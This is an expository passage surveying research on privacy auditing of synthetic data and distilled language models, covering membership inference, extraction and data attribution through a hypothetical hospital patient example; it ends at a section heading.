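Counting word pairs misses most of the ways one record might influence a large body of text. Training on a note about a rare infection could make related symptoms, drugs and topics slightly more common across thousands of synthetic notes, even if none of them repeated its phrases. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that collects such small effects. The paper compares these effects to the hidden transmission of traits that researchers have observed between teacher and student models.

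The test trains a second language model on the synthetic data, which amounts to hard distillation, and then examines that model. The researchers score each canary by how much this training raised its probability:

score = log P(canary, after training on the synthetic data) − log P(canary, before that training)

The second term corrects for text that any language model would predict easily. Training adds up the faint influences, as averaging did in the blood test example.

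Mitchell and colleagues at Google used emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public during a federal investigation. They prepared 6,000 canaries of each kind, planted 3,000 and held back the rest for comparison. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the emails and planted canaries, then had it write 100,000 synthetic emails. Finally, they trained a copy of the original Gemma model on the synthetic emails for five passes.

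A language model wrote most of the canaries, at varying sampling temperatures, when prompted for a realistic email from inside an energy company around the year 2000. A canary written at a temperature of 0.8 reads like a normal message, such as one about a propane delivery running 18 hours late. At 2.0, the message begins plausibly but soon becomes nonsense. An auditor can create such canaries without looking at any private record, read them freely, and plant many copies without exposing a real person.

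The table shows how many of the planted canaries each attack found at a false positive rate of 1%, when the training data contained ten copies of each canary. Guessing would find 1% of them.

| Kind of canary | Word pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary opening, unusual ending | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Model-written, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Model-written, temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
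| Model-written, temperature 3.0 | 1.5% | 24.3% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The word-pair attack found almost nothing. Its results barely changed whether a canary appeared three times or ten, which suggests they were mostly noise. The comparison is a little unfair to Meeus and colleagues, since their version used several comparison datasets and this one had only the dataset due for release. The researchers expect comparison datasets would strengthen both attacks.

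The row for real emails is the most relevant to ordinary people, because nobody designed those messages to be easy to find. The second model still identified about one in eight of them. But detection depended on repetition. With three copies of each canary, no kind tested had a detection rate above 2.8%. The researchers did not run this test on canaries that appeared only once, so we can conclude little about a patient with a single note.

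Canaries written at high temperatures probably do well here because they are unusual enough to affect training, but easier to memorise than random tokens since they come from a model of the same family as the generator. Many also begin like a real email, so the generator may produce their openings. The best temperature depends on how much of a model the developer fine-tunes. In experiments on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the model memorised normal text best when fine-tuning changed very few parameters, and stranger text when it changed more.

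The choice of canary can determine whether an audit finds a problem. When Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the small model with too little differentially private noise to give a meaningful guarantee, the model-written canaries exposed a worrying leak that the older kinds missed.

Planting canaries can make the synthetic data worse, since they made up 6.4% of the training data and the generator may imitate them. When this happens, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training two models with identical settings. The hospital plants canaries in one model's training data and audits that model's output, then uses the other model to generate the public data. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and the audit tests a similar dataset instead of the published one.

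### How much protection comes from withholding the model

Mitchell and colleagues applied the same score to the generator and to the second model, so their results show directly how much an attacker loses by having only the synthetic emails. They summarise each test by μ, the separation between two bell curves that would be as hard to tell apart as the two groups of canaries, measured at the threshold that most favours the attack. With 3,000 canaries in each group, perfect identification corresponds to a μ of 7.17. The attack on the generator identified the highest-temperature canaries perfectly, but the attack using only the synthetic emails never produced a μ above 2.52 for any kind of canary.

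The paper concludes that keeping the generator private gives significant protection, at least for ten copies and 100,000 emails, and that generated data is not safe to release merely because a model wrote it. Both conclusions follow from the results. A hospital choosing between publishing a generator and publishing its output should usually publish the output, but some patients whose details recur in their notes may still be detectable.

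The paper's pseudocode lists the planted canaries among the second model's training inputs, which would let that model learn them directly and make the test meaningless. But the main text and the appendix both describe training on the synthetic emails alone, and the results fit that description much better. Ten copies in a single pass were enough to make the highest-temperature canaries perfectly detectable in the generator. If the second model had trained directly on three copies of each canary for five passes, it would have processed each one 15 times, yet its detection rate stayed under 3%.

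This test requires less computing than attacks that use thousands of shadow models. Training the second model took four hours on 32 of Google's specialised chips, about a sixth of the computing time needed to generate the emails. The attacker also needs the original public model and the exact text whose membership they want to check, so someone who knows only that Varga attended the hospital could not use the test.

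### Copied digits in tables

Much of the data that hospitals share is in tables, with one row per patient and one column per measurement. The usual safety check rejects synthetic rows that are too close to a real one. Software typically treats each row as a point in space and measures the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest real one.

Language models can now generate tables too, writing each row as a string of characters. A model may therefore memorise a run of digits and reproduce it in a row that is numerically far from the original. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LevAtt, an attack that looks for such runs. It writes each row as text and compares it with the synthetic rows using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A row with an unusually close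 match in the synthetic data was probably in the training data.

Suppose Varga's viral load was 48,350. A synthetic row with 148,350 is 100,000 away, so a numerical check would rate it as very different from hers, even though the text differs by only one inserted digit. Another row, with 47,962, is only 388 away, but four of its five digits are different. The numerical check would rate the second row as the greater privacy risk, although the first is better evidence that the generator trained on her record. One such match proves little, but a row with twenty long measurements has many digits to compare.

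Ward and colleagues first tested generators that are not trained on the private table. The user places real rows in the model's prompt and asks for more like them, so a member is a row that was in the prompt. They used 35 public datasets and prompts of 32, 64 or 128 rows, for 315 runs per model.

| Generator | AUC, all runs | AUC, 20 most exposed runs | Members found without a false positive in those 20 runs |
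|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

Picking the 20 highest scores after the fact exaggerates them somewhat, and luck could explain much of the 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, but not the 0.97. In several runs with TabPFN-v2, a model built for tabular data, LevAtt separated members from non-members perfectly. In some runs of this kind, attacks based on numerical distance did no better than guessing. Three of those numerical attacks also agreed almost completely across the experiments, so a hospital would learn little more from running all three than from running one.

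Shorter prompts leaked more, which is unfortunate because people tend to use this method when they have few records. The researchers attribute the differences in leakage between generators to model size, but TabPFN-v2, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, leaked more than GPT-4o-mini.

Leaks were smaller when Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the generators on whole tables. RealTabFormer leaked the most, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70 on five datasets. Its developers had added a check during training on the distance between synthetic rows and the nearest real row, and reported that this improved privacy. GReaT, which uses the same underlying language model without that check, had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58. The check may have kept whole synthetic rows from closely matching real ones without preventing the digits inside real rows from being repeated.

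The attack also became steadily more successful as RealTabFormer generated more rows, from a quarter of the original table's size to ten times its size. On one dataset, the AUC rose by as much as 0.2 between a release the same size as the original table and one ten times larger. Each additional row is another chance that the generator will repeat something it memorised. If a hospital audits a small sample and then publishes a much larger file, the audit may underestimate the risk.

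Older generators that produce a whole row at once, such as CTGAN and TVAE, showed no leak of this kind. Prediction models trained on their output averaged AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88 on real data, compared with 0.92 for RealTabFormer. For some hospitals, that drop in AUC would be small enough to accept in order to avoid the leak, although LevAtt's failure doesn't rule out other attacks on those generators.

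Ward and colleagues also propose a defence that makes the language model choose less likely digits more often as it generates data. It cut LevAtt's AUC from as much as 0.79 to 0.55 with little loss of quality. They strengthened the defence until LevAtt failed, so the result doesn't show whether it would work against other attacks.

### Evidence from rows that resemble nobody

A generator can also reveal a record by producing slightly too many rows in its neighbourhood, none of them especially close. Ward (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, describes an attack on this effect. The attacker takes a reference sample from the same population, adds the target's record, and measures whether the enlarged sample makes the nearby synthetic rows more probable:

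score = log p(nearby synthetic rows, given the sample and the target) − log p(the same rows, given the sample alone)

A high score means the synthetic data look more like the output of a generator that trained on the target. Across 1,525 runs with nine types of generator, this attack ranked first more than twice as often as any other. Attacks that used distance to the nearest synthetic row did well only in the few runs where the generator had reproduced records almost exactly. A distance check therefore detects near-copies and fails mainly when a record's influence is more diffuse.

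The signal was usually weak, however. Even in the 100 runs with the highest scores, the attack's median AUC was only 0.594. An insurer could not conclude much about a typical individual from this attack. Averages can again hide a few exposed people, but these results don't show that synthetic tables routinely identify everyone behind them.

### One patient across several tables

Hospital databases usually keep patients, visits, prescriptions and test results in separate tables and link them by patient number. Varga might have one row in the patient table and sixty in the others. An organisation that publishes a synthetic version of the whole database has to consider what all those rows together reveal about a patient.

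Suppose Varga made five visits, each of a kind that one patient in twenty has made. No single row would identify her. If the visits were independent, only one patient in 3.2 million would have made all five. Real visits are related, so the combination would be less rare, but a synthetic patient with the same series of visits could still point to her. A row-by-row check would miss this because each visit is ordinary on its own.

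*Finding Connections* (2026) describes an attack called MT-MIA, which compares each person's full set of linked rows instead of single rows. It represents the database as a graph, in which a person's rows are points and the links between tables are lines. The paper shows that protecting each row does not necessarily protect the person the rows belong to. Differential privacy has the same problem when a developer counts each of a person's notes as a separate record.

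Ward's dissertation, which includes this work, reports that attacks on single tables consistently underestimate how much a linked release reveals about a person. ClavaDDPM and RelDiff, two generators that reproduced the original databases closely, leaked a substantial amount of information. A third leaked less but produced much poorer data. With ClavaDDPM, the source of the leak differed from one database to another, so an auditor cannot assume the linked tables are safe after checking only the main patient table.

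### Models that others train on the release

Once the hospital has published its synthetic notes, anyone can train a model on them. A company that did so would have a model two steps away from Varga's records, and might reasonably describe its training data as artificial. The second model in Mitchell and colleagues' test was also two steps away from the original emails. Its only Enron-derived training data was synthetic emails, but it still assigned measurably higher probabilities to many of the planted messages than to the held-back ones.

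To test whether such a model would disclose text, the researchers also prompted it with the first 50 tokens of a canary. They counted the next ten tokens as a success if they were within a set number of edits, from zero to five, of the true ending. Because a model can predict some endings from general knowledge of English, they subtracted the number of successes on held-back canaries. The second model completed substantially more of the planted canaries than chance would explain, which Mitchell and colleagues regard as a real privacy risk for the people in the original data.

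It was best at completing canaries written at a temperature of 0.8, which read like everyday business emails, but membership was easiest to detect for much stranger text. An attacker who already has a message can more easily tell whether it was in the training data if the message is strange. But a generator is more likely to write a plausible message, and a later model can only learn to complete what the published data contain or suggest. By that logic, a routine sentence giving Varga's diagnosis is easier to recover from a company's model than a garbled one, provided her doctors repeated it often enough.

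This attacker already has 50 tokens of the original message, and each message appeared ten times in the training data. The test also used the same base model for the generator and the second model. A company might start from a different base model or mix the synthetic notes with other text, and either could weaken the effect. Membership was easiest to detect after limited training on the synthetic emails, so longer training does not necessarily strengthen the effect.

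The hospital controls the file but not these later models, most of which it will not know about. By the data processing inequality, a company without other access to the notes can learn no more about them than the file contains. The hospital can therefore best protect Varga by testing the complete dataset before releasing it.

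## Why studies of student models disagree

A hospital that releases a student model has to test the student itself. Published tests of student language models seem to contradict one another. Some researchers found that distillation removes most memorised text, some that students inherit it, and others that students expose members of the training set about as much as their teachers do. Their results differ mostly because they measured different things and compared the student with different models.

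### Four studies with different conclusions

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest membership test, covering six distillation methods and three model families (GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2). The students were not trained on the teachers' private examples. The test used seven attacks to distinguish 1,000 of those examples from 1,000 that were in neither the teacher's nor the student's training set. On the largest OPT student, the strongest attack had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method, compared with 0.98 on the OPT teacher.

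At a false positive rate of 1%, the average attack found only about 1.6% of members in the GPT-2 students and 1.8% in the OPT students, compared with 1% for guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also report in their introduction that students memorise 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorised. But in their detailed results, 11.35% is the share of examples for which the student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens out of 32. An example where both models reproduced two tokens would count, but one where the teacher reproduced 32 and the student 31 would not. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of the teacher's memorised text a student can repeat.

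Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, studied copying and reached a more worrying conclusion. They trained large translation models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, then trained smaller students on these teachers' translations of the same source sentences. The students therefore saw every source sentence, but only the 18.4% of original translations that their teachers reproduced.

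In their most telling test, a model received at most the first three quarters of a source sentence. If it still wrote the complete original translation, it had probably memorised it. Of the translations each model reproduced exactly, the share it had probably memorised was on average 57% higher for students than for models of the same size trained on the original translations. For English to German, the teacher had probably memorised about 36,000 translations, the student 22,000 and the same-size model 12,000.

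In *From Teacher to Student*, Singh (2025) found the opposite. Singh trained a GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 instructions and answers, then distilled it into student models using the same data. The teacher reproduced 65.4% of the sampled training answers word for word. A model with 120 million parameters reproduced 33.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.9% after hard distillation and 10.0% after soft distillation.

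In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) compared 12 pairs of already released models, such as BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT. Three attacks had similar overall accuracy on teachers and students, but Cui and colleagues concluded that students protect members less well, because the attacks correctly labelled more of the students' members.

The table compares these studies with three that earlier sections described. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

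| Study | Did the student train on the private records? | Distillation | Teacher and student sizes | Training length | Leakage measured | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | No, in the main tests | Soft | Small image, table and text models | Under 15 seconds per image model | Membership | Both |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Soft and hard | 1.5B to 0.1–0.8B; 2.7B to 0.1–1.3B; 7B to 3B | – | Membership; tokens reproduced | Average |
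| Dankers and Raunak | Source sentences, with the teacher's translations | Hard | Transformer-large to Transformer-base | Teacher 300,000 steps, student 100,000 | Exact translations, including from partial sources | Average, with subgroups |
| Singh | Yes; instructions only in hard distillation | Soft and hard | 1.5B to 0.1–0.8B | – | Exact answers | Average |
| Borkar and colleagues | Yes; first 50 tokens only in hard distillation | Soft and hard | 12B to 1.4B; 7B to 1B; 8B to 1.7B | Teacher 3 passes, student 4 or 5 | Exact match of 50 tokens | Average |
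| Cui and colleagues | Assumed | Varies | 12 released pairs, up to 27B | – | Membership | Average |
| Lu and colleagues | Questions, but not the reference answers | Soft, on-policy | Students of about 2B to 4B | – | Membership of records used in distillation | Average |

### Comparing the student with the right model

The three studies that counted exact copies all found that students copied less than their teachers, but they disagree about whether a student copies less than a model of the same size trained directly on the records. Dankers and Raunak found that it copies more, while Singh found that it copies less, as did Borkar and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues show that information about members reaches the student, but they had no directly trained model for comparison, so they can't say whether a hospital would do better or worse by training a small model on its notes directly.

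The type of distillation does not explain the disagreement about copying. Dankers and Raunak used hard distillation, but so did the other two studies in some experiments. In those experiments, Borkar and colleagues' student copied less than half as much as the same-size model, and Singh's students copied 31% to 60% as much, depending on their size.

Students may copy more when the teacher's outputs contain more original text, but this alone doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Borkar and colleagues' teacher reproduced 0.33% of passages, the translation teachers 18.4% of translations, and Singh's teacher about 65% of answers. If this were the only factor, Singh's hard students should have copied the most relative to same-size models, but they copied much less than those models did.

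Extra training does not explain the disagreement. In a small additional experiment, Borkar and colleagues continued pretraining a Pythia model on about a million passages. The student trained on the passages five times and memorised 0.06% of them, whereas an ordinary model of the same size trained on them once and memorised 0.27%.

The most likely remaining explanation is that the task was translation. A sentence has few good translations, so a model can match the original through skill as well as memory. The students translated better than the same-size models, which could explain why they reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations overall. Skill can't easily explain the 57% increase on partial sentences. A teacher's translations tend to be more uniform than those of many human translators, which may make them easier for a student to complete from a fragment. Dankers and Raunak did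 not test that directly.

How the teacher generated its translations affected how much students memorised. In beam search, a model tracks several candidate translations before choosing one. When the teacher used beam search with two or five candidates, students in one language pair memorised slightly less than the same-size model, but students in another pair still memorised more.

The students also memorised translations that the teacher had written itself, which made up 59% of all the cases found with partial sentences. These translations can still disclose private text. When given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student completed the translation with the name of a website. That name appeared in the part of the source sentence that the researchers had left out, and the student had learned it from the teacher's translation. If a hospital's teacher model rewrote Varga's notes,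 a student could memorise her diagnosis in the teacher's words, and a search for her doctor's exact words would miss it.

### A loss that lowered both kinds of leakage

Singh agrees with Zhang and colleagues about reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a different way of matching probabilities. The usual soft loss weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises a student for giving low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. The reverse loss weights each token by the student's probability, so the student can give low probability to some of those tokens, provided that it avoids tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

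When Zhang and colleagues changed only the loss, the reverse version gave the lowest membership AUCs. In Singh's study, student models trained with this loss reproduced 6% to 9% of answers, while models of the same sizes reproduced 33% to 52% after ordinary fine-tuning. The two studies used the same public dataset and some of the same models, so a hospital should repeat the test on its own notes.

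Methods that use the reverse loss often train the student partly on text it has written, which may undo some of the benefit. As Zhang and colleagues increased the share of such text from 0% to 100%, the AUC of one attack on an OPT student rose from 0.76 to 0.83. They suggest that the student's text may already contain some of the private data, and that training on that text reinforces what the student has learned.

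Choosing a smaller student also helped. The average AUC was about 11% lower for the smallest OPT student than for the largest, but performance relative to the teacher fell from 98% to 83%.

### Why temperature seems to work in both directions

Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced copying, while Jagielski and colleagues found that it made membership easier to detect. Both results can be true, because the student model in the first study had trained on the private text and the one in the second had not.

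When a student trains on Varga's note, the teacher's target for each position usually gives the true next word a high probability. A higher temperature spreads some of that probability over other words. A student that matched the softened target exactly would reproduce the teacher's original probabilities when run at a temperature of 1. A small student can't match it exactly, and because it uses some of its limited capacity to fit the other words, it probably gives the true one a lower probability.

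A student that never sees Varga's note can learn about it only from small changes in the teacher's answers to other questions. Suppose the teacher chooses between two diagnoses with logits of 6 and 3, and training on the note raises the lower logit to 3.3. The table shows how much this raises the student's target probability for the less likely diagnosis.

| Temperature | Without her note | With her note | Change, in percentage points |
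|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Almost none |
| 1 | 4.7% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 20.6% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 33.7% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 42.6% | 43.3% | 0.7 |

A very low temperature hides the trace of her note almost completely, which fits Jagielski and colleagues' result. A high temperature also shrinks the trace, but this protects her less than it seems to. The distillation loss usually includes a factor that compensates for the temperature scaling, and anyone who sees the teacher's softened answers can reverse the scaling.

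No study in the table measured both copying and membership in the same students while varying the temperature, so this explanation is still untested.

### Why copying and membership pick out different records

An extraction test measures how probable a record is under the released model. A membership test measures how much training on the record changed that probability:

extraction depends on log p(record, after training with it)

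membership depends on log p(record, after training with it) − log p(record, after training without it)

Suppose one of Varga's notes contains a stock sentence that a model would complete correctly 90% of the time without training on her note and 95% of the time after training on it. The model will readily repeat the sentence, but this is almost no evidence that it trained on her note. Another sentence describes her unusual combination of illnesses, and training on it raises its probability from one in 10⁴⁰ to one in 10³⁰. The model will almost certainly never write this sentence, but the ten-billion-fold increase in probability could reveal that her note was in the training data.

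Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared types of task. Membership was easiest to detect for creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, with AUCs close to 0.90. The AUC was under 0.60 for classification and questions about a supplied passage, yet students reproduced the most text on these tasks. A likely reason is that classification has few possible answers and a model can often copy the answer to a question from the passage, so it might give the right answer without having trained on the example.

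The translation study supports the same conclusion. Dankers and Raunak estimated how much each sentence pair's probability depended on whether the teacher had trained on it. The students did not reproduce the pairs with the strongest dependence unusually often. A low copying rate is therefore poor evidence that membership in the teacher's training data is hidden, especially for a patient with an unusual record.

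Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found the same split between detecting membership and extracting text in ordinary language models. Of the 1,000 records their attack ranked most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most exposed member, the chance was about one in 100,000 per attempt.

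### How many attempts count as extraction

Hayes and colleagues express this risk as the number of attempts an attacker needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the true text, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The attacker would also need a way to recognise the true text among the false ones.

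Borkar and colleagues, Singh, and Dankers and Raunak used a stricter test, in which the model gets one attempt and chooses the most probable token at each step. This test can miss text that an attacker could realistically obtain. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of completing a sentence from Varga's note correctly, but one of the words is only the second most probable choice at that position. The sentence would not count as memorised under the one-attempt test, but an attacker who sampled 230 completions would have a 90% chance of seeing it.

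Distillation could therefore make copying look rarer than it is, by lowering a passage's probability just enough that it fails the test. But Borkar and colleagues found that their student gave low probabilities to many passages the same-size model had memorised, so part of the reduction is probably real. Counting the attempts needed to reproduce each passage would show how much of it is.

### Attacks that are too weak

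A weak membership test can miss most of what a stronger one finds in the same student, as Lu and colleagues found with on-policy distillation. Most existing attacks check whether the student gives the reference answer a high probability, but only the teacher receives that answer during distillation, so the student is never directly trained to produce it.

Their own attack has the student write eight new answers for each record. At every token it calculates

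gap = log p(token, student) − highest log p(token, any reference model)

The eight reference models were trained on similar data without the record. A positive gap means the student gave the token a higher probability than all eight did. The attack averages the gaps, giving positive ones full weight and negative ones a small weight.

In one mathematics student model, only 7% of tokens had positive gaps. About 83% of the tokens with the largest gaps came from members, compared with 49% of those with negative gaps. A plain average over all tokens hid this difference almost completely, with an AUC of 0.502.

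| Attack | Text that it scored | Mean AUC over 15 students |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest existing attack | Mostly the reference answer | 0.614 |
| Strongest existing attack | New text from the student | 0.826 |
| Lu and colleagues' attack | New text from the student | 0.875 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from testing better text, and the rest from a better way of scoring it. Unlike Jagielski and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did not train shadow copies of the whole process from teacher to student, which also made their attacks weaker. Their AUCs of 0.64 to 0.83 may therefore understate what a determined attacker could find in the same students.

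Strong tests often assume an attacker with extensive access. In Lu and colleagues' test, the attacker knows the full record, has the original model, the teacher and the training settings, and can read the student's token probabilities. The attack still detected members when the student returned only text, and it worked with reference models trained on synthetic data.

*Policy Alignment* (2026) presents another test for on-policy distillation, which looks for the questions used in training. It measures how much closer the student has moved to the teacher on a given question:

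gain = distance from teacher before distillation − distance from teacher after distillation

Training on a question pulls the student towards the teacher directly on that question, but only indirectly on others. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a membership test based on this difference needs the student's full probabilities before and after distillation, the teacher or a substitute for it, and known members and non-members from the same training run. A hospital has all of these and could use the test before releasing the student, but someone who can only ask the released student questions could not.

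### How much a strong attack finds in a larger model

A strong attack can also show that models reveal little about which texts they were trained on. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and tested them with the likelihood ratio attack. When each model made a single pass through an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. The model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, while the one with 1 billion had an AUC of 0.553.

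Training on the same data more than once raised the attack's AUC substantially. The AUC was 0.620 against a model trained once on a full dataset and 0.744 against a model of the same size trained twice on half the dataset, although both models processed the same number of tokens. In another experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The extra passes did not help the attack at very low false positive rates, where it sometimes found fewer members than before.

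These results help explain why Zhang and colleagues' teachers scored so much higher, with AUCs often above 0.9. Those teachers were trained on only 5,500 private examples, and developers commonly make several passes over small datasets when fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes on its notes is in a similar position, and doctors often copy text between notes, which adds more repetition. Low scores on models trained on a single pass through a vast web dataset therefore shouldn't reassure the hospital.

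Hayes and colleagues also found that results for individual records were unstable. For many records, the attack had close to a 50% chance of correctly identifying a member, and changing the order of the training data alone could change the result for such a record. Averaged across all records, the chance of a correct identification varied by about 14 percentage points between training runs.

### When members and non-members differ anyway

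A membership test can also appear to succeed because its members and non-members come from different sources. Hayes and colleagues criticise studies that take non-members from text published after the model's training data. Such studies have reported AUCs of about 0.8, but their attacks may be detecting newer topics or a different style rather than membership. In controlled comparisons, the same kinds of attack often do barely better than guessing.

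Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They randomly split one dataset whose examples all dated from March and April 2023. They also found that only 1.1% of seven-word sequences overlapped between the private examples and the students' inputs.

Cui and colleagues tested BERT and GPT-2 on members and non-members that differed in more than membership. BERT's members came from a collection of books, and its non-members from a set of instructions published in 2024. The test contained equal numbers of each, so random guessing would be right half the time, but the loss attack on BERT was right only 10.3% of the time. Reversing every answer would have made it right 89.7% of the time. The attack relies on a model predicting its training text more easily than other text, but BERT evidently predicted the instructions more easily than the books. The score therefore shows a difference between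 the two datasets and very little about membership.

Cui and colleagues' finding that students protect members less well has another problem. They chose the threshold for calling a record a member at random, subject to a minimum number in each group. They report enough detail about the loss attack on one pair of Llama models to work out how many records of each kind it flagged.

| Model | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Overall accuracy |
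|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 44.2% | 49.9% |
| Student, Llama 3.2 3B | 76.6% | 73.0% | 51.8% |

The attack identified more members in the student mainly because it flagged far more records, both members and non-members. It performed no better than chance on the teacher and only slightly better on the student. Cui and colleagues report similar trends in other teacher-student pairs. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that distillation made members easier to identify, and the similar accuracies for teachers and students show mostly that the attacks were weak.

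### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A research team could test most of these explanations together by training 128 small teachers, each on the notes of a random half of a hospital's patients. Hayes and colleagues found that doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved their attack's AUC by only 0.2%.

Each teacher would be distilled into eight students of the same size. Four would train on the notes used to train the teacher, and four on notes from a separate group of patients at the same hospital. In each group of four, one student would use hard distillation and the other three would use soft distillation, at temperatures of 0.5, 2 and 4. The team would also train an ordinary model of that size directly on each teacher's notes. This makes 1,152 models in addition to the teachers, fewer than Hayes and colleagues trained.

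The team would then measure, for each patient and each model, how many attempts it takes to extract a sentence and how well a strong attack detects membership. A random draw would decide who is a member, so members and non-members would not differ systematically in any other way. The results for each patient would also show whether distillation fails to protect a few people even when average leakage is low.

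If the training target is what reduces copying, students trained on the teacher's own notes should copy less than the ordinary model. If withholding those notes from the student matters more, copying should almost disappear in students trained on other patients' notes, whichever loss they use. Membership might still be detectable in those students, as Jagielski and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found.

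The temperature results would be especially informative. A higher temperature should reduce copying in students that train on the private notes, and make membership easier to detect in students that don't. If copying and the ease of detecting membership instead moved in the same direction in both groups, the explanation above would be wrong.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Singh reports how many passes their models made through the training data, so we can't tell from their results how much of the leakage came from distillation and how much from a teacher that had trained too many times on the same few thousand examples. Running the whole experiment with one pass through the notes and again with ten would help separate the two causes.

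## Whether an influence can be traced to one person

Suppose a company's student model, distilled from the hospital's teacher, is given a description that matches Varga's and assigns HIV a probability of 90%. A strong membership test might show that her note was in the teacher's training data, but not that the note caused this answer. The student could have learned this association from other patients with similar illnesses, or from a medical textbook. Data attribution means working out how much of a model's behaviour depends on particular records.

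Detection and attribution can give different results. An attacker may easily detect an unusual note even though removing it would change none of the answers that doctors ask for. If two patients share the same rare combination of illnesses, removing either patient's notes would leave the student's answer almost unchanged, even though the student would not have given that answer with both patients' notes removed.

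### Comparing students with and without the record

Two training runs on the same records produce different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the records. In hard distillation the teacher usually picks its words at random too. One student whose teacher had Varga's note and one whose teacher did not therefore prove little. A usable definition compares averages over many runs:

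influence = average of m when the teacher had the record − average of m when it did not

Here m is any measurement of the student, such as the log probability it gives to HIV after a certain description. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define this quantity for a single model in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* and call it mean influence. The same definition applies to a teacher followed by a student, and the "record" can be all of one patient's notes. Averages can miss some effects. In a small example from the paper, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more across the retrained models.

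Measuring influence directly requires training many models. If Varga's note shifts m by a tenth of its standard deviation between runs, the hospital would need about 1,600 students of each kind, each with its own teacher, for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. Jagielski and colleagues could compare more than 1,000 models, some trained with a given record and some without it, because each model was tiny.

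### Following a small change through two models

We can estimate the effect of deleting the record with less computation by using calculus to find how quickly the student changes as the record's weight in the teacher's training falls. Let θ be the teacher's parameters and φ the student's. The teacher minimises its average loss over n records. The student minimises a distillation loss that depends on both φ and θ, because the teacher supplies the targets.

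1. Lowering the record's weight by a small amount ε moves the teacher's parameters by ε × H_T⁻¹ × g. The gradient g gives the slope of the loss on that record. H_T is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the teacher's total loss curves around its minimum.
2. The new teacher gives slightly different targets, so the student is no longer at its minimum. It moves by −H_S⁻¹ × C for each unit of change in θ. H_S is the student's Hessian, and C describes how the slope of the student's loss changes with the teacher's parameters.
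3. Multiplying by ∇m, the slope of the measurement with respect to φ, converts the student's movement into a change in behaviour.

Removing the record completely corresponds to ε = 1/n. Influence is the value with the record minus the value without it, which reverses the sign:

influence ≈ (1/n) × ∇mᵀ × H_S⁻¹ × C × H_T⁻¹ × g

In the blood test example, the teacher stores the mean of 1,000 readings and the student copies that mean. Varga's reading is 3s above the mean of the others. With squared-error losses, both Hessians equal 1, C is −1 and g is −2.997s. The formula gives an influence of 0.002997s, close to the true value of 0.003s.

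Soft distillation suits this method because the teacher's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. Generated text changes in jumps. If the teacher always writes its most probable token, a tiny change in θ usually leaves the text exactly as it was and occasionally replaces one word with another. The slope is then zero almost everywhere and undefined at the points where a word changes. The solution is to average over all the texts the teacher might write:

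expected loss = Σ q(text) × student's loss on that text

Each text's probability, q, varies smoothly with θ, so the average does too. There are too many possible texts to sum over, so the average has to be estimated from samples, which are noisy. Suppose Varga's note raises the probability of a diagnosis from 4.7% to 6.3%. In soft distillation, the student receives that exact change. In 100 sampled answers, the diagnosis would appear about five times without her note and six times with it, and each count would typically vary by about two by chance.

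The closest published formula covers pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, link the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values. In a test, their method traced facts to their sources better than one that ignored pretraining. The assumption can't hold between a teacher and a student with different numbers of parameters, so in distillation the link has to run through the teacher's outputs, as C does above. To save computation, Bao and colleagues also score only training texts similar in meaning to the question, which could miss a note that affects an answer on an apparently unrelated subject.

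### Where the estimate breaks down

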